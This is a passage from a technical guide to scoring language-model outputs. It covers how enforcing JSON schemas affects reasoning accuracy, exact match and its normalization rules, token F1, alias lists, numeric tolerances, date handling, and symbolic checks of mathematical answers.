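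### A proof that masking is harmless, and its assumptions

Llama's result looks impossible at first, because Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower expected accuracy. Suppose the correct answer consists of *T* tokens. Without masking, the probability that the model writes it is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ, with the last factor belonging to token *T*. Masking divides each factor by the *Z* for that step, so

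probability with masking = probability without masking / (product of all the *Z* values)

Each *Z* is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so neither it nor the product can exceed 1. Dividing by the product therefore never lowers the probability of the correct answer, and raises it if the mask removes any token that the model might have written on the way to that answer. In the table of next tokens, model A's chance of writing "increase" rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

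The proof assumes that the prompt is the same with and without masking, that the model has already produced the same reasoning, and that the constraint allows the correct answer. The last assumption fails if the list of allowed options omits the correct one, or if the correct answer is 3.6 and the field accepts only whole numbers.

The assumption about reasoning fails whenever the decoder enforces JSON from the first character, because the mask then affects the reasoning too. A JSON string can't contain a bare line break or an unescaped quotation mark, and every backslash in mathematical notation must be doubled. The XML rules in *The Format Tax* were stricter and banned < and > inside the text, so a model couldn't write an inequality in the usual way. Restrictions like these can change how a model reasons, and the proof doesn't establish whether the changed reasoning will be better or worse.

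The proof also counts only one string as correct. Before masking, model A wrote "up" or "increase" 70% of the time, and a lenient scorer would accept both. After masking, it wrote "increase" 60% of the time. This doubled its exact-match score from 30%, but the new score is still below the 70% that a lenient scorer would have given its free answers. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by counting a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format.

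Their experiments agree with the proof. On the last-letter task, six Qwen models first reasoned freely and then put their answers into JSON. Enforcement raised their scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points, but it required an answer of exactly four letters as well as valid JSON. Across all the experiments, rules about the content of the answer helped by up to 17.4 points, and did so more consistently than rules about its format. Content rules give the models a hint, so an evaluator who adds them should use the same rules for every model.

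When the researchers constrained the reasoning itself by forcing replies to begin with "Let's think step by step", scores usually improved, but Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 fell by 6.6 points.

Verma's measurement and the proof can therefore both be right. If the prompt stayed the same and the schema allowed the correct answers, the most likely reason Llama did worse is that enforcing the schema changed or cut short its reasoning. Verma calls such models "grammar-fragile", but the term doesn't explain the cause.

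### Schema size and room to reason

The size of the schema makes a large difference. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition problems and varied how much JSON they had to write. Fan put the schema in the prompt and did not use constrained decoding. The scores, in percent, were:

| Output requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
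| JSON with an answer field only | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| JSON with one reasoning field added | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| JSON with structured steps | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
| Full nested schema | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

GPT-4o's score fell to 17% when the schema had no field for reasoning and recovered completely when one was added. The other two models' scores didn't drop with that single field either. The full schema, which asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, and steps with checks, lowered the scores of all three models.

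A long schema also makes the prompt longer, which might lower scores by itself. Fan tested this with instructions that asked for the same content in prose. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 88.7% with a short request for step-by-step reasoning, 80.7% with the long prose instructions and 52.5% with the full JSON schema, so most of the loss came from the JSON rather than the longer instructions.

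Much of Haiku's JSON loss came from the 2,048-token limit on replies, which 49% of its full-schema replies hit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below free reasoning. GPT-4o-mini never hit the 2,048-token limit, and raising it barely helped, so its loss needs another explanation. Fan's explanation is that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning for limited capacity, and that strong models have capacity to spare.

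The evidence for that last part is weaker than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the full schema in the original run, about the same as with free reasoning. When Fan repeated the test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan blames a change in Anthropic's service, but the result could also mean that the schema sometimes lowers Sonnet's score. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME competition, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

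Constrained decoding can also fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* tested six models on extracting data from 35 documents each, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured output mode. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, although structured output is meant to guarantee valid output. Of the net loss of 30 valid outputs, 26 came from the résumé schema, which every provider rejected in structured output mode.

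Where the providers did accept a schema, structured mode lowered accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. On credit agreements, GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. On research papers, GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, counting invalid outputs as failures in both rounds. Structured mode also moved the schema out of the prompt, so the test can't separate the effect of the prompt change from that of the decoder.

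### Why the studies disagree

Some models appear in more than one of these studies, which makes the studies' other differences easier to see. Asking for JSON did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score in *The Format Tax*, but lowered it by 36 points in Fan's main test. *The Format Tax* used small schemas, with fields for reasoning and an answer, and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's main test used the full nested schema and allowed a quarter as many tokens. With a small schema, Haiku's score did not drop in Fan's test either.

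Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on arithmetic problems when Verma enforced JSON. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) studied models that take customers' orders. There, a schema raised Llama's score for getting the meaning of an order right from 31.7% to 36.0%, a difference that could be chance. Taking an order requires the right items and quantities but no long chain of calculation, so there is less reasoning for the format to disrupt.

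Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 4.2 points higher on GSM8K when asked for JSON. On competition mathematics, where the problems are harder and need more reasoning, Lee and colleagues found that it scored 9.1 points lower. Lee and colleagues also found that 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-form ones, and that correct answers most often became wrong when the reply got much shorter or much longer.

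The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Tam and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when they asked for JSON without specifying the fields, but 23.4% when they specified them. Scores also varied widely between different wordings of the same request. About 60% of the model's JSON replies on GSM8K didn't parse, so much of the drop probably came from broken formatting rather than poor reasoning.

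When the answer is already in the text, enforcing the schema makes little difference. Singh and colleagues kept the schema in the prompt and added enforcement for three models that extracted facts from 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by −0.7, +2.2 and +3.3 percentage points. Invalid outputs count as zero, so even these small changes may have little to do with how well the models extract facts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 23.7% to 27.0% correct, while its share of valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6%. Dividing the correct share by the valid share gives about 28% correct among valid outputs, with or without enforcement.

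The results suggest that asking for JSON lowers scores the most when a problem needs a lot of reasoning and the schema is large, leaves no room for reasoning, or comes with a tight length limit. No single study varied all of these separately, so their relative importance is still uncertain. The drop also varies too much between models for an evaluator to correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

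### Reasoning first, then filling the schema

The safest approach is to let the model reason freely and fill in the schema afterwards. For the Norvane question, the evaluator would first ask for an answer in ordinary prose, without mentioning JSON. A second call would work like Answer Regeneration, with the schema in place of the word "Answer:". The evaluator can use constrained decoding for this call, since the reasoning is already fixed, as the proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes.

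Lee and colleagues tried this on their six open-weight models. Compared with reasoning and formatting in one step, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Fan got a similar result within a single reply by telling models to think first and format second. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%. With free reasoning, they scored 89.0% and 59.6%, respectively.

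The second call can introduce mistakes. Tam and colleagues found that converting prose to JSON slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B. The evaluator should therefore audit this step like any other extraction. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it produces a particular token, and constrained decoding starts there. This added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

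Reasoning models already separate the two steps by thinking first. In Lee and colleagues' tests, turning on thinking significantly improved formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons but made them worse in 11, so it's less dependable than a second call. The length limit also has to leave enough room for the thinking. In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% in prose because its thinking mode was on and its replies hit the limit before reaching an answer.

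A single call with a schema makes sense when people will use the model that way. If a company plans to fill its database with such calls, any accuracy lost to the format in the test will also be lost in use. An evaluator who has to use a single call for other reasons should keep the schema small, put a reasoning field first and set a generous length limit. Having each model also answer a sample of the questions in prose will show how much accuracy it loses to the schema.

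## Exact match and word overlap

Once each value is in its own field, the evaluator can compare it with the reference answer. The strictest method, exact match, also works when a question has several accepted answers. Let norm(*x*) be the text *x* after normalization, *a* the model's answer and *R* the set of accepted reference answers, which often has only one member. Then

EM(*a*, *R*) = 1 if norm(*a*) = norm(*r*) for at least one *r* in *R*, and 0 otherwise

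Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, reviewed 52 question-answering datasets and found that those with short answers mostly use exact match and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

### What normalization changes

Many evaluators take their normalization rules from SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), whose questions ask for a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. The paper that introduced it, *SQuAD* (2016), ignores punctuation and articles. The official scoring script, a copy of which is on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, works in four steps:

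1. Put the text into lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce every run of spaces to one space.

VisualQA, a benchmark of questions about images, has different rules. According to VisualQA's *Results Format Overview*, its program keeps decimal points, apostrophes and colons, turns number words into digits, and replaces most other punctuation with a space. The two sets of rules give these results:

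| Original text | SQuAD rules | VisualQA rules |
|---|---|---|
| The Beatles! | beatles | beatles |
| 2.5 million | 25 million | 2.5 million |
| two albums | two albums | 2 albums |
| 2:50 pm | 250 pm | 2:50 pm |
| s-block | sblock | s block |
| -5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vitamin A | vitamin | vitamin |

Both sets of rules can accept wrong answers. Deleting the decimal point makes 4.0% match 40%, and both sets also accept 5 for -5 and "vitamin" for "Vitamin A". The SQuAD script turns the multiple-choice option "A" into an empty string, so a blank reply matches it exactly. Option letters therefore need their own rules, just as numbers do.

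### Aliases, substrings and edit distance

The simplest way to reduce false rejects is to add more accepted answers to *R*. Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, includes a question about who runs Apple. The reference answer is "Timothy Donald Cook", so exact match rejects "Tim Cook". In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) collected other names for the reference answers from Wikipedia and the knowledge base Freebase. This raised the average number of accepted answers per question from 1.74 to 13.04 on Natural Questions and from 1 to 14.03 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

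The same system's exact-match score then rose from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are named entities, such as people and places. The researchers read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged 48 correct for Natural Questions, 50 for TriviaQA and 47 for SQuAD.

Alias lists are quite safe, but they contain some errors. Si and colleagues found "France" listed as an alias for Paris, which would be wrong for a question about a city, and "Everton F.C." listed as an alias for "the people's club" in a question that asked for the football club's nickname. Alias lists also help little when the answer is a description, because descriptions have too many paraphrases to list.

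*Substring matching* accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in it. This works for answers written as full sentences, but it ignores the text around the match. If the reference is "Canberra", it accepts "Sydney, not Canberra". If the reference is "increase", it accepts "either an increase or a decrease", although the model has named two incompatible options. If the reference is "effective", it accepts both "not effective" and "ineffective", and requiring whole-word matches would exclude only "ineffective".

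*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) compares substring matching with human grading. Llama-2 13B answered questions from five MMLU subjects without seeing the answer options. Its accuracy under substring matching differed from its accuracy under human grading by 16.8 percentage points on average. Substring matching can't match "NYC" to "New York City", and it would accept "a bank run" when the correct answer is "run" in the sense of moving quickly on foot.

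False rejects seem to be the larger problem in practice. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) applied substring matching to 7,500 answers from five models. It produced only 11 false accepts, judged against the majority verdict of three people. They call the method "exact match", so it's worth checking what a paper means by the term. A model that often hedges between options would produce more false accepts.

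Searching only the start of the reply leaves a model less room to list alternative answers. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) looks for the reference answer in the first 50 tokens. This check generally gave lower scores than a language-model judge, but it led to the same conclusions about which methods worked better.

Another approach is to tolerate small differences in spelling. The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A program computes it by building up from the beginnings of the strings. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one string and the first *j* of the other, with *d*(*i*, 0) = *i* and *d*(0, *j*) = *j*. Then

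*d*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, and *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*

where *c* is 0 if the two characters at those positions are the same and 1 otherwise. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

"Daoism" and "Taoism" differ by one letter out of six, so their similarity by edit distance is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. "Effective" and "ineffective" differ by two insertions, and the longer word has 11 letters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/11 = 0.82. Any cut-off that accepts the first pair will almost certainly accept the second. Edit distance is useful for typing errors in long names, but not for dates or product codes, where one character can change the meaning.

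### Partial credit with token F1

Token F1 compares whole words (its "tokens" are words separated by spaces, not the word pieces that a language model writes). After normalization, the program counts how many words the answer and the reference share, ignoring their order. Then

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

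If there are several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1.

Word-overlap F1 can give a higher score to an answer that reverses the reference's meaning than to one that only adds a detail. Suppose a field is for a person's nationality, the reference is "American", and the model writes "American film director". One of the answer's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The reference's only word is in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. If the reference is "effective" and the model writes "not effective", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67.

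The "reason" field for Norvane has the same problem. The reference, "It raised the price of its cordless drills", has seven words after normalization. A correct but reworded reason, "It had started charging more for its battery-powered drills", has nine words and shares only "it", "its" and "drills" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.38. The incorrect reason "It lowered the price of its cordless drills" shares six of its seven words with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.86.

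The table below compares the methods on six answers. Exact match gives 0 to all of them.

| Reference | Answer | Correct? | Substring | Edit similarity | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American film director | yes | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mount Everest | Mt. Everest | yes | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Poland | The early Polish state | yes | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| effective | not effective | no | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
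| increase | an increase or a decrease | no | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | 0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The answer about Poland comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), and the one about episodes comes from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). No cut-off for edit similarity or token F1 separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. Every way of relaxing exact match accepts more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and how many of each depends on the answers being scored.

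The cut-off also matters. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, marked 1,688 answers by hand and compared their verdicts with those from token F1. The verdicts differed on 303 answers at a cut-off of 0.3, 51 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7. So 0.5 worked well on that dataset, where most answers were short, but an evaluator can't know whether it will work on a new dataset without marking some answers by hand.

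Longer answers get low scores even when they are right. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about treating HIV, tested a version of F1 adapted to medicine on reworded copies of its own reference answers. The copies scored only 0.53, although rewording should have kept them correct.

### How many correct answers exact match rejects

People don't always match each other's wording either. To measure human performance, *SQuAD* treated one person's answer as the prediction and the other people's answers as references. Humans scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by token F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". On *ReCoRD* (2018), where the answers are names from a news passage, the two human scores were almost the same, at 91.3% and 91.7%.

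The main study of false rejects is *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). "Open-domain" means the system receives a question without a passage containing the answer. The researchers took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged every answer without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), which a third person settled.

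Ten of the systems searched Wikipedia and gave short answers. The other two were versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which answered from memory. One received only the question, while the other also saw 64 example questions with answers. Some of the scores, in percent:

| System | Exact match | Human judgment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | +58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | +41.9 |
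| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | +12.9 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | +18.6 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | +19.9 |

Showing InstructGPT the examples raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its true accuracy by only 4.4. The examples mostly taught it to answer in the style of the references. Anyone who relied on exact match would have mistaken this change in style for a large gain in knowledge.

The ranking changed as well. EMDR² came first by exact match, but InstructGPT with examples came first by human judgment. Its lead of 2.7 points amounts to only eight questions, so the order of the top systems is uncertain. The weak overall agreement with human judgment is much clearer. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

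The published scores put 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and 17 of those 24 pairs include InstructGPT. Among the other ten systems, tau is about 0.66. Exact match lowered each of their scores by 12.9 to 22.3 points, so the errors partly cancelled out, as they did among models with similar formatting in the studies of pattern matching.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected:

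- About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as the reference in different words. Some were other forms of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Others were whole sentences containing the reference, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995".
- Another 20.6% answered questions with many correct answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly.
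- A further 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, as "1960" is less specific than "July 4, 1960".
- About 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. For example, the reference for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", but the correct answer is "Mestizos".

About a third of the false rejects come from open-ended questions, ambiguous questions and wrong references. Better string comparison can't fix these cases; they require better questions or references. Substring matching would recover full-sentence answers that contain the reference, but these made up only 10.1% of the total.

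The researchers also tried references written as regular expressions, which can match several wordings. On 444 questions from an older competition, this method still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. However, it ranked the seven systems tested in the same order as people did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

### Whether newer models have the same problem

The systems in that study are old, including InstructGPT, which is far behind current models. Newer studies still find large gaps, though none repeats the experiment exactly.

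The most direct evidence that exact match undercounts correct answers comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), in which physicians graded answers from several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. At least one model reproduced the reference exactly in about 757 of 3,720 cases. No single model could therefore have scored much above 20% by exact match. The physicians judged the best model to be right 66.0% of the time, so exact match would have understated its accuracy by at least 45 percentage points.

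*Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap in answers to questions about whom people had married. Exact match accepted 669 answers. The researchers estimated from a hand-checked sample that about 2,757 others were also correct, so exact match found only about a fifth of the correct answers. They describe the answers it accepted as 100% right "by definition", which is true only if the references are correct and normalization hasn't removed anything important.

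The ranking of newer models can also change with the scoring method. *The Illusion of Progress* scored answers to NQ-Open with ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores that includes ROUGE-L, and with a language-model judge. When the models were shown some examples, Mistral's score rose from 7.8% to 20.9% under ROUGE but fell from 39.0% to 35.8% under the judge. Llama's rose from 24.2% to 28.1% under ROUGE and fell from 43.2% to 29.2% under the judge. The judge makes mistakes too, but the pattern resembles the one for InstructGPT, where examples improved the style of the answers much more than their content.

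### What counts as the same answer

Comparing a scorer with human judgment assumes that people agree on what counts as the same answer, and they often don't. Organizers of quiz contests have worked on this for decades, because contestants complain about inconsistent rulings. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) adapted their rules for language models in *PEDANTS*, a later version of *CFMatch*. They drew on the rules of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs school and college contests, and of the television show *Jeopardy!*. The earlier version gives examples of how the rules work:

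| Difference from the reference | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Another name | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| Numbers | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", if the question asks for a year | "18 feet" for "16-20 feet" |
| Less detail | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
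| More detail | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| Similar wording | "Solar energy from sun" for "Solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |

The other two rules reject irrelevant or inaccurate answers, and accept correct answers that are missing from the reference list.

These rules depend on the question as well as on the two strings. For the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", "Europe" is wrong if the reference is "France" but right if the reference is "Europe". *PEDANTS* accepts "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" but rejects "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" when the question asks when Biden became president, although token F1 gives both answers 0.5.

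Other evaluators have different rules about how specific an answer must be. *Return or Revise?* (2026) tells its language-model judge to give no credit for "broader or narrower answers", so that judge might reject "August 3, 2009" when the reference is "2009". Kamalloo and colleagues accepted both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the 50th star joined the American flag. The *PEDANTS* rule on dates would probably reject "1960" if the reference were the full date. Some of the false rejects in Kamalloo and colleagues' study would therefore count as correct rejections under stricter rules.

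People disagree about answers even when they have written rules. When two people applied the *PEDANTS* rules to the same 6,626 answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Jeopardy!* has had to reverse some of its rulings. For example, the show first rejected "endoscope" when the expected answer was "laparoscope", but later accepted it. An evaluator should therefore write down how specific an answer has to be before grading starts, and give human graders and automatic scorers the same rules.

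Li and colleagues also trained a small program to apply their rules. It predicts the type of question and the relevant rule, then uses these with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves to decide whether an answer is correct. It can therefore require more overlap for a date than for a person's name. Its judgments matched people's more consistently than exact match did, but it failed on synonyms it hadn't seen in training, such as "cold" and "chilly".

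### When exact match is the right choice

In tests by Li and colleagues, exact match scored 10,000 answers in about three seconds on an ordinary processor and cost nothing, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Cheaper models have since narrowed the price difference, but exact match has other advantages. It always gives the same result for the same two strings, and anyone can see why it rejected an answer. A language-model judge may score the same answer differently after its provider updates it.

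It works best when a field has only one correct form:

| Type of field | Suitability of exact match |
|---|---|
| Fixed options, true or false | Good, if the schema lists the allowed values |
| Identifiers and codes | Good, if normalization keeps every character that matters |
| Names of people, companies and places | Only with a good list of aliases |
| Numbers and dates | Only after converting them to a standard form |
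| Descriptions and explanations | Poor |

Sometimes the evaluator can change the field so that exact match becomes fair. *Less Is More* (2026) had models write queries that search a program's source code. Qwen 72B scored 26.7% when the researchers compared its queries with the references as strings, but 43.3% when they ran the queries and compared the results. Many queries differed from the reference but returned the same result. The gap was smaller when the model filled in a JSON specification, which an ordinary program then turned into a query. The program always produced the same query from the same specification, which removed many harmless differences.

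An evaluator can ask for a country's two-letter code instead of its name, so that "US" replaces "United States", "USA" and "America". But this also tests whether the model knows the code, so the prompt should include a list of codes if that knowledge isn't part of the test.

For names, a practical method is to run exact match first and read a sample of the answers it rejects. If some are correct, the evaluator can add them to the alias list and rescore every model within seconds. The sample should include answers from all the models, because aliases collected from only one model's answers would favor that model.

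## Numbers, dates and mathematical expressions

The string "4.0" differs from "40" by one character and shares none with "four", so edit distance rates it as closer to "40", even though 4.0 equals four and 40 is ten times as large. BERTScore can also give a wrong number almost the same score as the right one. A scorer should instead parse each numeric answer into a number with a known unit, then compare the numbers.

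### Choosing a tolerance

A model that calculates Norvane's rise from raw revenue figures might get 3.97%, while the reference gives 4.0%. To allow for such differences, let *a* be the answer, *r* the reference, *m* a fixed margin and *f* a fraction. The scorer accepts the answer if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ the larger of *m* and *f* × |*r*|

With no fixed margin and a reference of 4.0, the rule gives these results:

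| Answer | Difference | *f* = 0.1% (allows 0.004) | *f* = 1% (allows 0.04) | *f* = 10% (allows 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.97 | 0.03 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 3.7 | 0.3 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| 0.04 | 3.96 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 40 | 36 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

If the reference answer is 4.0%, an answer of 0.04 is correct when it is expressed as a fraction, and the scoring program can multiply it by 100 before comparing. The program should do this only when the text or the schema shows that the number is a fraction. Converting every rejected answer would also accept answers that wrongly state that revenue rose by 0.04%.

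The right tolerance depends on why correct answers differ. If they differ only by rounding, a fixed margin works best. A reference of 4.0 stands for anything from about 3.95 to 4.05, so the margin should be 0.05. A relative tolerance of 1.25% would give the same margin here, but would allow 0.5 on a reference of 40.0. A relative tolerance makes more sense for estimates, because their errors usually grow with the value.

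For fields that are percentages, evaluators need to say whether a tolerance of "1%" means 1% of the reference value or one percentage point. If the reference is 4%, the first accepts answers from 3.96% to 4.04%, and the second accepts answers from 3% to 5%.

*From Numbers to Judgment* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tested financial analysis and set a different tolerance for each numeric field before scoring. It allowed 5% on a property company's main earnings figure, 10% on the share of earnings paid out, and 15% on an estimate of its properties' income relative to their value. For the earnings figure, the model also had to name the right measure, so a correct number with the wrong label failed.

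Relative tolerances are too strict near zero. If the reference is 0, any fraction of it is also 0, and the scorer rejects an answer of 0.001. Python's `math.isclose` function behaves this way unless the programmer sets a fixed margin. But with a fixed margin, the scorer can accept an answer with the wrong sign. If the margin is 0.05 and the reference is 0.02, it accepts −0.03, a small fall instead of a small rise. The Norvane schema avoids this by putting the direction in its own field.

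### Years, counts and identifiers

Some numbers, such as years, need an exact comparison. If the correct answer is 2026, even a relative tolerance of 0.1% would make the scorer accept any year from 2024 to 2028, because 0.1% of 2026 is just over 2.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found the same problem in a mathematics scorer with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. The scorer rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or above. This change cannot be inferred from the overall false-accept rate on these answers, which was 16.0%.

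Counts, such as the number of ways to arrange some objects, should match exactly, but an estimate of a city's population can have a tolerance. Identifiers should stay as strings because parsing "00417" as a number deletes the leading zeros. Many programs also can't store every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly, so two different 17-digit account numbers can become equal.

### Signs, units and local formats

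The meaning of a number also depends on where it appears. In a company's accounts, "(23)" usually means −23, but in a mathematics answer the brackets normally don't change the value. A parser has to recognize both the hyphen (-) and the longer minus sign (−) in negative numbers, since models use both.

In Germany, "4,0" means 4.0 and "1.234" means 1234. A program that deletes commas as thousands separators turns the German "4,0" into 40, the same mistake as in the wrong-number answer about Norvane. No program can interpret "1.234" reliably without knowing which convention the writer used. JSON numbers avoid the ambiguity because they always use a point for decimals and have no thousands separators.

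Normalization should convert "two hours" and "120 minutes" to the same unit before the scorer compares them. Amounts of money need a separate field for the currency, preferably a code such as USD or EUR, because the dollar sign could mean US, Canadian or Australian dollars. The scorer can then compare the code exactly and the amount with a tolerance. It should only convert between currencies if the question specifies the exchange rate or its date. Financial tables often give figures "in thousands", so the extractor has to multiply every number it takes from such a table by 1,000.

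Evaluators should decide how to treat ranges before scoring starts. If the reference value is 4.0%, "between 3% and 5%" contains it, but so does "between 0% and 100%". Taking the midpoint doesn't solve this, because the midpoint of 0% and 8% is also 4%. If the question asks for one number, the simplest policy is to reject ranges. If the reference is a range, the schema should have separate fields for the lower and upper ends, and the scorer should compare both.

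### Dates

The date 06/07/2026 is June 7 in the United States and July 6 in Britain. The ISO 8601 standard avoids this ambiguity by putting the year first, then the month and day, as in 2026-06-30. Once the model's answer and the reference answer are both in this form, the scorer can compare them exactly, or count the days between them if the question allows an approximate date.

Incomplete dates can be scored incorrectly because some date parsers fill in a missing day with the first of the month or the current day of the month. "June 2026" might become 2026-06-01, which looks like a wrong date instead of an incomplete one. JSON Schema's "date" format doesn't allow "2026-06", so a schema that permits incomplete dates needs separate fields for the year, month and day, with null for missing parts. The scorer can then compare only the parts that the question asks for.

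Times also need a time zone. When it is 11:30 p.m. on June 30 in New York, it is already July 1 in London, so the scorer should convert both times to the same zone before comparing their dates.

### Comparing mathematical expressions

Answers in mathematics can be equal without looking alike. If the reference is (*x* + 1)² and a model writes *x*² + 2*x* + 1, the scorer needs to do some algebra. Many scorers use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, in three steps:

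1. Parse both strings into expressions that the library can manipulate.
2. Subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result.
3. Accept the answer if the result is zero.

Here, expanding the square and subtracting leaves 0. Simplification can't always show whether two expressions are equal, because no algorithm can decide this for all expressions built from ordinary functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. Scorers therefore often also compare the expressions' decimal values.

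Math-Verify, a scorer from Hugging Face, adds rules for extracting answers and for comparing sets, matrices and rounded numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3 and treats the union of {1} and {1, 4} as equal to {1, 4}. But Xin found that it rejected a correct answer of 1/2, written in LaTeX markup, when a period followed the fraction.

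A test for algebraic equivalence doesn't check whether an answer does what the question asked. If the task is to factor *x*² + 2*x* + 1, a model that repeats the expression passes the test. If the question asks for an exact value, 0.333333 is arguably wrong.

The choice of scorer can change results a lot. When Hugging Face used Math-Verify to rescore 3,751 models on 1,324 hard competition problems, scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because the old scorer couldn't extract answers from the boxes these models usually put them in. The increase therefore reflects better extraction as well as better comparison.

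### How often rule-based verifiers are wrong

Researchers often call a program that checks answers a *verifier*. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three verifiers that use fixed rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with two people on a sample of 1,000. On answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the verifiers accepted the following shares of the correct answers, in percent:

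| Verifier | MATH | Skywork-OR1 (harder mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (general science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 88 | 47 |

False accepts were rare, with at least 98% of the answers that each verifier accepted being correct. One false reject was an answer of 45° when the reference was π/4. The two are the same angle, but a program that compares only the two expressions has no information that the question is about angles. The verifiers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with more complicated answers.

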